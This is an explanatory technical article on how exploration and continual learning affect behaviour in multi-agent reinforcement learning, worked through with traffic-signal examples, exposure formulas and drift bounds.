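# Managing exploration and keeping behaviour stable in multi-agent reinforcement learning

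## How agents that learn together explore

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards the actions that have scored well. To find those actions, it must sometimes explore, which means trying an action it does not currently rate as best. When several agents explore at once, each one's exploratory actions affect the results the others learn from.

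The running example is traffic signals, which the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) counts among the earliest and most studied uses of the method in transport. The set-up follows *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025), which models nine junctions on a 3×3 grid of streets. Each junction is an agent that picks one of eight phases, each a set of traffic movements that can have green together without conflict. It bases the choice on 64 numbers about nearby traffic and 15 about the lights at its own and four neighbouring junctions, covering which phase is on, for how long, and whether the signal is clearing between phases. In a similar simulation, *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026), the agents choose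 a phase every five seconds and the learning does not control the safety timing, so exploration can produce a badly chosen green but not a dangerous one.

A driver sometimes sees a signal give five seconds of green to an empty side street while a queue waits. On another occasion, the avenue that used to flow eastbound in the morning starts to flow westbound and stays that way. The driver can't tell from the lights what caused either event, but the causes are different, and different settings control them.

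### The game the signals play

The standard model is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines it as a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, a discount factor γ, a distribution over starting states, and a transition rule. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the actions that all the agents take at the same time. With a single agent, the model becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. The definition lets every agent see the whole state. A signal that sees only its own neighbourhood plays the partially observable version, where it has to act on its history of observations.

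An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the joint policy is the set of all agents' policies. Each agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of its future rewards, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γᵏ. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a rule of thumb that γ = 1 − 1/T corresponds to looking about T steps ahead. With five-second steps, γ = 0.99 therefore gives a signal a horizon of a little over eight minutes.

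The choice of reward decides what kind of game it is. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish cooperative settings, where goals align, from adversarial and mixed ones. If each signal's reward counts only the cars on its own approaches, the game is mixed, since a signal can clear its queue by dumping it on the next junction. The 3×3 study avoids this by training on the sum of the local rewards. (It also has all nine signals share one policy. The examples below let each signal keep its own.)

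A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy at which no agent can raise its own return by changing its policy alone. Suppose two neighbouring traffic signals on an avenue can each time their greens for eastbound or westbound traffic. If they pick the same direction, cars pass both junctions without stopping and the pair scores 10. If they pick different directions, cars stop at the second light and the pair scores 0. Claus and Boutilier (1998) studied a game with these payoffs in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. Both signals choosing eastbound is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing westbound. If the westbound pattern were worth only 6, it would still be an equilibrium, because a signal that switched alone would bring the score down to 0. Garrido-Merchán proves that when agents share a reward, the best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium, but an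 equilibrium can fall short of the best by any margin, so agents that have settled on one may still perform poorly.

### One learning update, and what the agent gets to see

Q-learning is the learning rule used in most of the examples that follow. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed:

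Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves.

Suppose a signal's reward is minus the number of waiting cars, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. In some state, its estimates are −39.5 for east–west green and −40 for north–south green. Its greedy policy, which always picks the highest estimate, would show east–west, but this time the signal explores and shows north–south. Five seconds later, six cars are waiting and the best estimate in the new state is −30. The observed target is −6 + 0.9 × (−30) = −33, which is 7 higher than the old estimate, so the new estimate is −40 + 0.1 × 7 = −39.3. North–south now leads by 0.2, so this one exploratory action has changed the greedy choice in this state, at least until a later update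 reverses it.

With a single agent, Q-learning converges to the true values if the learning rate falls slowly enough and the agent keeps trying every action indefinitely. The second condition is the formal reason to explore. *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information* (2026) states that value estimates are reliable only after enough visits to each state-action pair. A traffic signal controller that always chose its top-rated phase would never correct an estimate that was too low for another phase.

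An independent learner updates its table from its own actions and rewards, without seeing what the other agents do. A joint action learner observes the others' actions and keeps a value for every combination. In the avenue game, the independent learner stores two values and the joint action learner stores four. With nine signals of eight phases each, the independent learner stores eight values per state and the joint action learner stores 8⁹, about 134 million, so nobody keeps the full joint table for a real street grid.

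The extra information also helps only a little. Claus and Boutilier ran both kinds of learner on the 10-or-0 game and averaged the results over 100 trials. The independent learners coordinated quickly and ended up on each of the two patterns about half the time, and the joint action learners did only somewhat better. This is because a joint action learner picks its move by weighting its four values by its beliefs about what the partner will do, and the resulting averages are more or less the numbers an independent learner would have reached.

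An agent that can see the others' actions still doesn't choose them. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a warehouse robot fleet in which a central scheduler sees everything and issues every robot's move. The fleet is then in effect one agent with a very large set of actions, and single-agent methods apply. If the network is unreliable, so that each robot acts on its own sensors, the problem becomes a multi-agent one again.

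### Four ways to explore, and the setting that controls each

The simplest method is ε-greedy. With probability ε, the exploration rate, the agent picks an action at random from the whole set; otherwise it takes the action it currently rates best. The random draw can also select the best action, so that action has probability 1 − ε + ε/|A| and each of the others has ε/|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. With eight phases and ε = 0.05, the top-rated phase gets 95.6% and each other phase 0.6%. A signal that decides every five seconds makes 720 decisions an hour, so it draws at random about 36 times, and about 31 or 32 of those draws select a phase other than the top-rated one. Global exploration, the chance that at least one of the nine signals is exploring at a given step, is considerably higher than the rate for one signal. Definitions of the exploration rate vary, so published values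 should be checked before they are reused. Claus and Boutilier, for instance, use "exploration probability" for the chance of a non-best action, which here would be 4.4% rather than 5%.

ε-greedy treats the second-best phase and the worst one alike. Softmax, or Boltzmann exploration, favours the more promising: it picks action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/T), where T is the temperature. Take only the two phases from the worked update, rated −39.5 and −40. At T = 1 the signal shows them 62% and 38% of the time. At T = 0.1 the split is 99.3 to 0.7, and at T = 10 it is close to even.

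T is measured in units of reward, so an engineer who switches from counting delay in cars to counting it in seconds changes the amount of exploration even if T stays the same. ε does not depend on the units of reward. Softmax also changes the probabilities more gradually than ε-greedy when one action's estimate overtakes another's. The update above raised the estimate for north–south from −40 to −39.3, which under softmax at T = 1 moves its probability from 38% to 55%. Under ε-greedy with ε = 0.05 and the same two phases, the probability jumps from 2.5% to 97.5%.

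Entropy regularisation rewards the agent for keeping its policy random. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action, and ln 8, about 2.08, if it picks evenly among eight. The method adds the policy's entropy, multiplied by an adjustable strength η, to the reward at each step. At η = 0.5 the bonus is at most about 1.04 a step, so a signal will accept at most about one extra waiting car per decision to keep its choices varied. For a single decision with fixed values, the policy that maximises expected value plus η times entropy is exactly the softmax with T = η. Over a sequence of decisions the two differ, because the regularised agent also counts the entropy it will collect later. With ε-greedy, an operator can set ε to zero at release and be left with the greedy policy. But a policy trained under an entropy bonus is itself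 random, and forcing it to take its most likely action every time produces a different policy, which needs separate testing.

All three methods explore one step at a time. The resulting back-and-forth, which *Reinforcement Learning* calls "dithering" in the case of ε-greedy, rarely becomes a sustained trial of anything new. Novelty bonuses address this by rewarding the agent for visiting unfamiliar situations. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the total reward is the external reward plus an intrinsic reward multiplied by a scaling factor η (unrelated to the entropy strength above). The designer sets this factor and can shrink it over time. A common intrinsic reward is one over the square root of the number of visits, which gives 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. When there are too many states to count, designers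 use substitutes such as the error of a model that predicts what will happen next.

Count-based bonuses reward novelty even when it teaches the agent nothing. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses an agent that can either inspect something informative or keep a changing display switched on. Over a long enough horizon, the count-based bonus is larger for the display, although the display carries no information about the world. A faulty vehicle detector that reports random numbers could similarly keep generating bonuses for a traffic signal. Neighbours that keep changing their behaviour probably have the same effect, since they keep producing traffic patterns the signal has not encountered. *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more broadly that the usual exploration methods assume a single learner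 and ignore how one agent's exploration disrupts another's learning.

### Why the environment will not hold still

If every other agent keeps a fixed policy, an independent learner faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Garrido-Merchán shows this by averaging the transition rule and the reward over the actions the others might take, weighted by how often their policies take them. After averaging, the only action they depend on is the learner's own. This works even if the other agents' policies are random, so it also covers an agent that explores at a constant rate and learns nothing.

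Once the other agents learn, the weights change, and so does the average. In the avenue game, suppose the neighbour prefers eastbound and explores with ε = 0.1. It then plays eastbound 95% of the time, so eastbound is worth 9.5 to the first signal and westbound is worth 0.5. If the neighbour stops exploring, the value of eastbound rises by 0.5 to 10. If the neighbour is still exploring at the same rate but an update switches its preference to westbound, the value of eastbound falls by 9 to 0.5. The streets and the scoring stay the same in both cases.

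When researchers call this environment non-stationary, they mean from the point of view of a single agent. *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (2026) points out that the joint Markov game stays stationary, while each agent's own problem changes as its peers update their policies. Q-learning's convergence guarantee no longer holds, because the values it estimates change during learning. Stored experience also becomes outdated. For example, a log of last month's traffic records how a junction behaved when its neighbours followed policies they have since changed.

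*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) notes that a central learner avoids this problem because it controls the joint policy. Giving each agent's value estimates access to all agents' actions helps less. Garrido-Merchán observes that these estimates stay stable only while the joint policy is fixed, and it changes during training. Independent learning can still work. Bowling and Veloso, whose 2002 work is summarised in *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), analysed conditions under which self-interested learners converge to stable strategies.

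### Frozen, retrained in batches, or still learning

How a system behaves in public depends on whether it keeps learning after release. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe the usual practice as "train-then-fix": engineers train the policy, release it and stop all updates. Such a system is frozen, as was AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol, during play. A system is retrained in batches if engineers retrain it and release a new version when its performance falls as the world changes. Its performance then declines between releases and rises with each new version. A continuously learning system updates while it serves people, as the ride-hailing company Lyft's program for matching drivers to riders has done since 2021. Behdin and colleagues argue that many released systems should learn continuously.

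The distinction between continual learning and a frozen policy is less sharp than the terms suggest. Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool, collects data from its users and releases an updated model every hour and a half to two hours. Behdin and colleagues count it as continual learning, but a programmer who uses it for one hour may well interact with a single frozen policy. A learner whose learning rate shrinks to zero also ends up frozen, even though no one chose when that would happen.

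Freezing a signal's value estimates stops it from learning but not from exploring. A frozen signal with ε = 0.05 still shows 31 or 32 non-greedy phases an hour indefinitely. Conversely, a signal with ε = 0 that keeps updating never takes an exploratory action, but its greedy policy can change whenever one estimate overtakes another.

A user's experience can therefore change in two ways. The first is an exploratory action, which lasts only until the next decision, although the queue it causes may take longer to clear. The method's exploration setting, such as ε or T, determines how often these actions occur. The second is policy drift, a lasting change in the joint policy caused by learning. A frozen system has no drift, so if its lights behave differently in December, the traffic has changed. With batch retraining, the policy changes in jumps, on dates the operator chooses and after any tests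 the operator wants to run. With continuous learning, it can change at any step, and an exploratory action may trigger the change, as it did at the junction where north–south overtook east–west by 0.2.

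## Calculating how often agents explore at the same time

With ε = 0.05, a single traffic signal picks a random phase on one step in twenty. On a grid of nine such signals, at least one does so on more than one step in three. If an operator tunes ε at one junction and copies the value across a city, the share of steps on which at least one signal explores will therefore be far higher than ε.

### From one agent's rate to the group's

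Suppose n agents each explore with probability ε, and each decides independently of the rest. A given agent does not explore at a given step with probability 1 − ε. Independence allows these probabilities to be multiplied, so no agent explores with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. In every other case at least one does, and global exploration is

ψ = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

The formula and the name come from *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012), a survey of the ways such learners fail to coordinate. In one of its tests, two agents each explore at ε = 0.05, so ψ = 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. This is slightly less than twice ε because both agents sometimes explore on the same step.

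When nε is small, it approximates ψ, and it is never less than ψ. It is also the average number of agents exploring per step, which keeps growing with n after ψ has levelled off near 1.

Joint exploration means that several agents explore at the same step, and full joint exploration means that all of them do. The number of explorers follows the binomial distribution. Exactly k agents explore with probability

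P(k) = C(n, k) εᵏ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of n. Setting k = n gives εⁿ for full joint exploration. At ε = 0.05 the results are:

| Agents | At least one explores (ψ) | Exactly one | Two or more | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0975 | 0.095 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 9 | 0.370 | 0.299 | 0.071 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10 | 0.401 | 0.315 | 0.086 | 10⁻¹³ |
| 100 | 0.994 | 0.031 | 0.963 | 10⁻¹³⁰ |

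On the nine-signal grid, at least one agent explores on about 266 of the 720 steps in an hour, and two or more explore on about 51. With ten agents, only one agent explores on nearly four-fifths of the steps that include any exploration. All ten explore together about once in 1.6 million years of five-second steps. With a hundred agents, an average of five explore on each step, so an agent almost never observes the value of its own action while all the others follow the greedy policy.

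Training usually starts at a much higher ε, where the same formulas give very different results. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains teams of five to ten units in the video game StarCraft II and lowers ε linearly from 1.0 to 0.05 over a million steps. At first, every agent in a team of ten explores at every step. After about 70,000 steps, the chance that all ten explore together has dropped to one half. At the midpoint, where ε = 0.525, it is about 1 in 630, although at least one agent still explores on 99.9% of steps.

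### Unequal rates, and working back from a target

If agent i has its own rate εᵢ, each agent contributes its own factor:

ψ = 1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − εₙ)

The chance that all agents explore at the same time is the product of their exploration rates. The chance that exactly one explores is the sum, over all agents, of that agent's rate times the chance that none of the others explores.

Suppose an operator connects a new signal with an exploration rate of 0.20 to eight established signals with rates of 0.01. Global exploration, ψ, is then 0.262, and the new signal explores on 76% of the steps where any signal explores. If the nine signals split the same total rate equally, at about 0.031 each, ψ would be 0.248. An equal split always gives the lowest ψ for a given total, because the product of the (1 − εᵢ) factors is largest when they are equal. The difference here is small, so it gives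 little reason to avoid unequal rates.

An operator who starts from an acceptable level of global exploration can turn the formula round:

ε = 1 − (1 − ψ)^(1/n)

For ψ = 0.1, each agent's permitted exploration rate is about 0.0105 with ten agents and 0.00105 with a hundred. The rate is almost exactly inversely proportional to the number of agents.

Lowering the exploration rate slows learning about neglected actions. With eight phases and ε = 0.05, a signal tries a particular non-greedy phase about once every 13 minutes. The interval grows to 64 minutes at the rate for ten agents and to ten and a half hours at the rate for a hundred. These are averages over all traffic conditions, so the signal tries that phase less often in any one state.

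Matignon and colleagues used a global exploration ψ of about 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1 in most of their experiments, and they recommend this pairing from experience. In games with more agents, exploration has to be frequent enough to find the good joint actions but limited enough to keep the noise down. For two of their learning rules, they raised ψ to 0.15 with four agents and 0.2 with five. With five agents, a ψ of 0.2 allows each agent an exploration rate of 0.044, compared with 0.021 for a ψ of 0.1. A target of 0.1 is a reasonable place to start, but there is no mathematical reason to prefer that exact value.

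### Random draws that pick the greedy action anyway

Global exploration counts every random draw, including the one in m that returns the greedy action. With m actions, an agent visibly departs from its greedy policy with probability

ε(1 − 1/m)

Replacing ε with this rate in the earlier formulas gives how often agents in the group visibly deviate. For ten agents with eight actions each and ε = 0.05, at least one agent visibly deviates on 36% of steps, while at least one draws a random action on 40%. With only two actions each, the rate of visible deviation falls to 22%, so ignoring the correction would overstate it by almost a factor of two.

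*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) analyses two Q-learners in a repeated game where each can cooperate or defect. It defines ε as the probability of a non-greedy action, so no such correction is needed, and 2ε − ε², the two-agent case of ψ, is the chance that at least one agent deviates from its greedy action. At the same ε, each agent deviates twice as often as one that explores by choosing uniformly between the two actions.

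The distinction also changes the ε calculated from a target. If the limit of 0.1 applies to visible deviations, the inverse formula gives the permitted deviation rate, and multiplying by m/(m − 1) converts it to ε. For ten agents with eight actions each, this raises ε from 0.0105 to 0.0120.

### Reaching one particular joint action

Discovering a better joint policy may require several agents to try specific new actions at the same step. An agent whose greedy action is something else plays the required one with probability ε/m. If N agents must all do this, the chance per step is

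(ε/m)ᴺ

An agent that already prefers its part of the combination contributes a factor of 1 − ε + ε/m instead, which is close to 1 when ε is small. The probability of trying the combination therefore depends far more on how many agents have to change than on how many there are in total.

*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) encountered this limit in a simulated fishery. Each month, every agent requests one of eight catch sizes from a shared lake, and the learning rule updates an agent's estimates only if all the agents have requested the same amount. With five agents and ε = 0.5, the chance of all five requesting a given amount that none of them currently prefers is (0.5/8)⁵, or 1 in 1,048,576. Training lasted a million steps, so such an amount would be updated about once in the entire run, on average, even though the lake has eleven states and each needs its own estimate. The agents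 did not learn the sustainable catch, and in a year-long test after training, the lake lasted 5.4 months on average.

Even two agents rarely explore at the same time. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jo, Lee and Han, 2026) uses a two-agent game with three actions, in which the matching pairs give rewards of 8, 7 and 6. At ε = 0.05, agents that have learned the best pair play it on 93.4% of steps. A given agent switches alone to a given alternative on 1.6% of steps. Both switch to the second-best pair on only one step in 3,600.

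After training, Jo and colleagues changed the payoffs so that the third pair became the best, and two established learning methods failed to switch to it. They attribute this mainly to the methods tracking a single best joint action, so rare visits explain at most part of the failure. They also point out that under independent ε-greedy, the chance of joint exploration shrinks exponentially with the number of agents, so most joint actions the agents try stay close to the current greedy one.

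One of their larger tests has 27 simulated soldiers with up to 36 actions each. If every action were available, there would be about 10⁴² joint actions. At ε = 0.05, the team would have a probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁷⁸ per step of choosing any particular joint action in which no soldier acts greedily.

Raising ε to 1 removes the bias towards the greedy policy, but there are still too many combinations to try. *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (2021) works out how long n fully random agents with L actions each need to play every joint action at least once. Let M = Lⁿ be the number of joint actions. When k − 1 of them have already occurred, the next draw is new with probability (M − k + 1)/M, so the average wait for a new one is M/(M − k + 1) steps. Adding up the waits gives

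M(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M) > M ln M = nLⁿ ln L

Most of the time is spent waiting for the last few combinations to come up. Two signals with eight phases each have 64 joint actions, and trying them all takes about 304 steps, or 25 minutes. Nine signals have about 134 million joint actions, which would take about 410 years. Both estimates assume a single traffic state and signals that always choose at random. A system with nine signals therefore has to learn without trying most of its joint actions. Whether this is harmful depends on how many of its agents affect one another.

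### Counting only the agents that matter

Matignon and colleagues tested a surface made of 270 small actuators, each an independent learner that pushes in one of four directions or does nothing. Together they have to move an object to a goal. At any step, only the actuators under the object or touching its sides, at most 16, affect its motion. All 270 receive the same reward, but an actuator away from the object can explore without changing the object's position or anyone's reward.

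Each actuator explores with probability ε = 0.0005 at each step. The probability that at least one of all 270 explores is ψ = 1 − 0.9995²⁷⁰, or about 0.13, which is about once every eight steps. For the 16 actuators that matter at any one step, ψ is about 0.008, or once every 125 steps. Using all 270 would make each agent's learning seem sixteen times noisier than it is. Which actuators matter changes as the object moves, but there are always 16.

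Exploration was also the smaller source of randomness in this test. The simulation made each actuator execute a random action with probability 0.001, whatever its agent had chosen. With both sources combined, at least one of the 16 actuators acts at random on about 2.4% of steps. Setting ε to zero would have reduced that by only about a third.

Which agents to count depends partly on the reward. Suppose each traffic signal's reward covers only its own approaches. The signal at the centre of the 3×3 grid has four neighbours, and at ε = 0.05 at least one of them explores on 18.5% of steps. A corner signal has two neighbours, which gives 9.75%. If the signals instead train on the summed reward of the whole grid, an exploratory action by any signal affects the reward they all learn from. Each signal then has eight others to count, and at least one of them explores on 34% of steps. Even with local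 rewards, counting only immediate neighbours gives a somewhat low figure, because queues from further away arrive a few steps later.

Steps differ in importance as well. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, separate exploration in single actions, which may cause a collision or a detour, from exploration that changes the course of a whole episode. In their test game, two firefighters each make an irrevocable choice that determines how the episode ends. At ε = 0.05, global exploration is 9.75% at that choice and 9.75% at any other step, but a random draw there can cost the entire episode. Where a system has decisions of this kind, they need their own, lower ε. (The chance that a user meets exploration at some point during a whole interaction is a separate calculation.)

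### Shared randomness and softmax

All the products above are valid only if the agents explore independently. Suppose instead that ten agents at ε = 0.05 use the same random number to decide whether to explore. Then either all of them explore or none do. The probability of global exploration falls from 0.40 to 0.05, while the probability of full joint exploration rises from 10⁻¹³ to 0.05. Designers sometimes want this. Bharadwaj and colleagues got their fishery to last the full year by giving the agents a common random seed, the number that starts a random number generator. It could also happen by accident, for instance if identical controllers restart from the same default seed after a power cut.

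Whether or not the agents explore independently, the average number of explorers per step is nε, and ψ lies between the largest individual rate and the sum of all the rates. For the ten agents, ψ is therefore between 0.05 and 0.5. It reaches 0.5 if the agents take turns, so that no two ever explore together.

An operator can detect a shared seed from the variance of the number of agents exploring per step, but not from the average, which is the same in every case. The variance is nε(1 − ε) if the agents explore independently, which is 0.475 for the ten agents, and n times as much, 4.75, if they all explore on the same steps. An operator who logs every random draw can check this in an afternoon.

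Softmax has no separate decision to explore, so there is no ε to put into the formulas. The nearest equivalent is the probability that an agent takes any action other than its top-rated one, which depends on the temperature and on the gaps between value estimates in each state. With nine signals, two phases per signal and T = 1, a gap of 0.5 makes each signal pick its lower-rated phase 38% of the time, and at least one signal does so on 98.6% of steps. With a gap of 5, these figures fall to 0.7% and 5.9%.

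The correct procedure is to calculate the group figure in each state and then average over states, weighted by how often each occurs. Averaging the individual rates first gives the wrong answer. If the grid spends half its time in each of these two conditions, at least one signal deviates on 52% of steps, but putting the average individual rate of 19% into the formula for ψ gives 85%. The group average also changes as learning widens or narrows the gaps, even if T stays fixed. In a running system, it is easier to record each agent's top-rated action alongside the one it took, and count the steps on which the two differ for at least one agent.

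## Measuring how much behaviour changes for a user

Global exploration describes one step across the whole system. A driver passes only a few signals but stays near them for many steps, then returns the next day, when learning may have changed how the signals behave. An operator therefore needs separate figures for exposure (the chance that an interaction contains an exploratory action), drift (how far learning has moved the joint policy) and outcomes (how far the service has changed). One can be high while another is zero. For example, a signal with a frozen policy and ε = 0.05 has steady exposure but no drift. Two delivery robots can swap jobs, which is a large drift, without delaying any deliveries.

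### Exposure over a whole interaction

Suppose an interaction lasts L steps and, at each step, k agents can affect the user. Together they make kL relevant decisions. If every decision is exploratory with probability ε, independently of the rest, the formula for global exploration applies with kL decisions in place of n agents:

exposure = 1 − (1 − ε)^(kL)

A driver who spends 100 seconds, or 20 steps, on a stretch of avenue with three signals encounters 60 signal decisions. The exposure, or probability that at least one of them is exploratory, is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.45, at ε = 0.01 and about 0.95 at ε = 0.05. A commuter who makes ten such trips a week at ε = 0.01 has a 99.8% chance of encountering at least one exploratory action.

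The result depends heavily on which decisions count as relevant. If each signal matters to the driver only while they approach it, the trip involves 20 decisions instead of 60, and the exposure falls from 0.45 to 0.18. With eight phases per signal, excluding random draws that happen to pick the greedy phase lowers the 60-decision figure from 0.45 to 0.41.

Interactions also vary in length, and using the average length in the formula overestimates average exposure. If half the trips last 5 steps and half last 35, the average length is still 20, but the average exposure is 0.40. For softmax agents, the operator has to calculate the share of logged trips in which at least one relevant agent did not take its top-rated action.

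To work back from a target exposure E, use

ε = 1 − (1 − E)^(1/(kL))

Keeping exposure to 5% on the 60-decision trip requires ε ≈ 0.00085. At that rate, a signal makes a random draw about once every 97 minutes and tries any particular non-greedy phase about once every 13 hours. A 5% limit for the whole trip therefore leaves very little exploration to learn from.

### Drift between two versions of the joint policy

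Let π be the joint policy before an update and π′ the joint policy after it. In a given state s, the total variation distance between them is

D(π, π′ | s) = ½ Σ |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|

where the sum runs over all joint actions a. This is the amount of probability that the update moves from some joint actions to others. It is 0 if the two policies are identical in that state and 1 if they have no joint action in common. It also equals the largest change in the probability of any event, a property that *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) uses. If the distance is 0.02, the chance that two neighbouring signals choose the same phase in that state, for example, can't rise or fall by more than two percentage points.

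In the earlier example of a single Q-learning update, the distance is 0.17 under softmax and 0.95 under ε-greedy. For a purely greedy policy, the distance in one state is always 0 or 1.

An update changes behaviour more in some states than in others, so an operator must decide how to combine these changes into one measure. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Multi-Agent Trust Region Optimization* (2021) uses the largest change in any state. This covers every user, but nobody can check every state of a large system. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) uses an average weighted by how often each state occurs. This average is easy to estimate from logs but can hide a complete reversal of behaviour in a rare state.

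With nine signals of eight phases, the sum has about 134 million terms for every state. Calculating each signal's distance separately avoids this sum, but gives only a range for the joint distance. Kontorovich (2024) notes in *On the tensorization of the variational distance* that, for agents that act independently, the joint distance is at least the largest individual distance and at most the sum of them all. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) proves the upper limit by replacing one agent's policy at a time. Each replacement moves the joint policy by that agent's own distance, so the total change can't exceed the sum of these distances.

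*Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) states that individual distances do not determine the joint distance, even approximately. Suppose each of ten two-phase signals has an individual distance of 0.01. If every signal raises one phase from 50% to 51%, the joint distance is 0.025. If every signal instead begins to show, 1% of the time, a phase it never showed before, the joint distance is 0.096. Seeing a phase that never occurred under the old policy proves that the new one is in use, whereas a move from 50% to 51% is hard to tell from chance even with ten signals to look at.

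### A limit on drift from KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is another measure of the difference between two policies, and it does add up across agents. For probabilities p before an update and q after it,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln[p(a)/q(a)]

If agents act independently, the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' individual probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and averaging over the old joint policy gives

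KL(joint) = KL(agent 1) + KL(agent 2) + … + KL(agent n)

*Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Li and He, 2020) uses this sum to control training. Trust-region methods improve a policy in small steps and keep the KL divergence of each step below a limit δ. Li and He give each of N agents a limit of δ/N. The agents' divergences then add up to at most δ, so the joint policy stays within the limit without any agent having to know the others' policies. If the agents share random draws, the divergences no longer add up this way, because the joint probabilities are not products of the individual ones.

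Pinsker's inequality converts KL divergence into total variation:

D ≤ √(KL/2)

Suppose ten agents each change by a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per update in every state. For an agent that chooses evenly between two actions, this allows the probability of one action to move from 50% to about 50.7%. The joint KL divergence is at most 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001, so the joint total variation distance is at most √0.0005, or about 0.022, per update. Over 20 updates, these distances add up to at most 20 × 0.022, or about 0.45.

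KL divergence adds across agents but not across updates, because it does not obey the triangle inequality, as *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) points out. Total variation does obey it, so an operator should add KL across agents, convert the sum to total variation once per update, and then add total variation across updates. Converting each agent's KL before adding would give a bound of 0.071 per update and 1.41 after 20 updates, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1.

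These limits suit policies whose probabilities change gradually. When a Q-learning signal with ε = 0.05 and two phases changes its greedy phase in a state, the KL divergence in that state is about 3.5, so a limit of 0.0001 rules out any such change. Without exploration, the KL divergence is infinite.

Splitting the limit equally also ignores which agents affect one another. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in MARL via Trust-Region Decomposition*, describe three agents, two of which interact while the third has no effect on either. Equal limits restrict the third agent needlessly and let the other two change too much. They train a network that estimates how individual changes combine and adjusts each agent's limit accordingly. On a street grid, an operator could start more simply by setting tighter limits for signals that feed the same bottleneck.

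### Why the limits soon become uninformative

The worst case assumes that every update moves the policy as far as it is allowed to, always in the same direction. With the same limit of 0.0001 per agent, the resulting figures are:

| Agents | Limit after 1 update | Limit after 20 updates | Updates until the limit reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.45 | 45 |
| 100 | 0.071 | none | 15 |

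For a system of ten signals that updates every five seconds, the guarantee would run out in under four minutes. To keep total drift below D over U updates, the KL limit for each of n agents has to be 2D²/(nU²). With ten agents and a drift limit of 0.1, that is 5 × 10⁻⁶ for 20 updates and 2 × 10⁻⁹ for 1,000, which leaves the system almost unable to change.

Comparing the current policy directly with the released one often gives a better bound. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. If 20 updates all push the same way, the joint KL between the first and last version is about 400 times that of a single update, and Pinsker's inequality again gives a bound of 0.45. If the updates push in unrelated directions and partly cancel out, the joint KL is only about 20 times that of a single update, and the bound falls to 0.1. Once the KL reaches 2, Pinsker's inequality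 rules nothing out. The alternative in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation*, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, D ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), still gives 0.93 there, which is valid but of little practical use.

Most trust-region methods limit the average KL divergence over states, not the divergence in each state. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) shows that this also limits the average total variation. But an average of 0.001 allows a KL divergence of 1 in a thousandth of the states. One signal could then cut the probability of choosing a phase from 50% to 3.5% in those states, which might be the ones where an ambulance is waiting.

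### How long interactions compound a change

Small changes at each decision add up to a large one over a trip. One way to measure this is to run the old and new policies side by side in the same traffic, with random draws matched so that they agree as often as possible. *Coordinated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2021) calculates the chance that they have disagreed by a given step as one minus the product, over all agents and steps, of the chances that they agree. This is the exposure formula with a change of policy in place of exploration. If the joint distance is at most 0.022 in every state, the probability that the two runs differ during a 20-step trip is at most 36%. If the distance is 0.45, this upper limit reaches 95% after five steps.

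After the first difference, the two runs may enter different traffic states and stay apart even where the policies agree. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TeamTR*, give a limit that includes this effect. For any quantity f that depends on the state and has a maximum size of F, the change in its long-run discounted average is at most

√2 · γ/(1 − γ) · √KL · F

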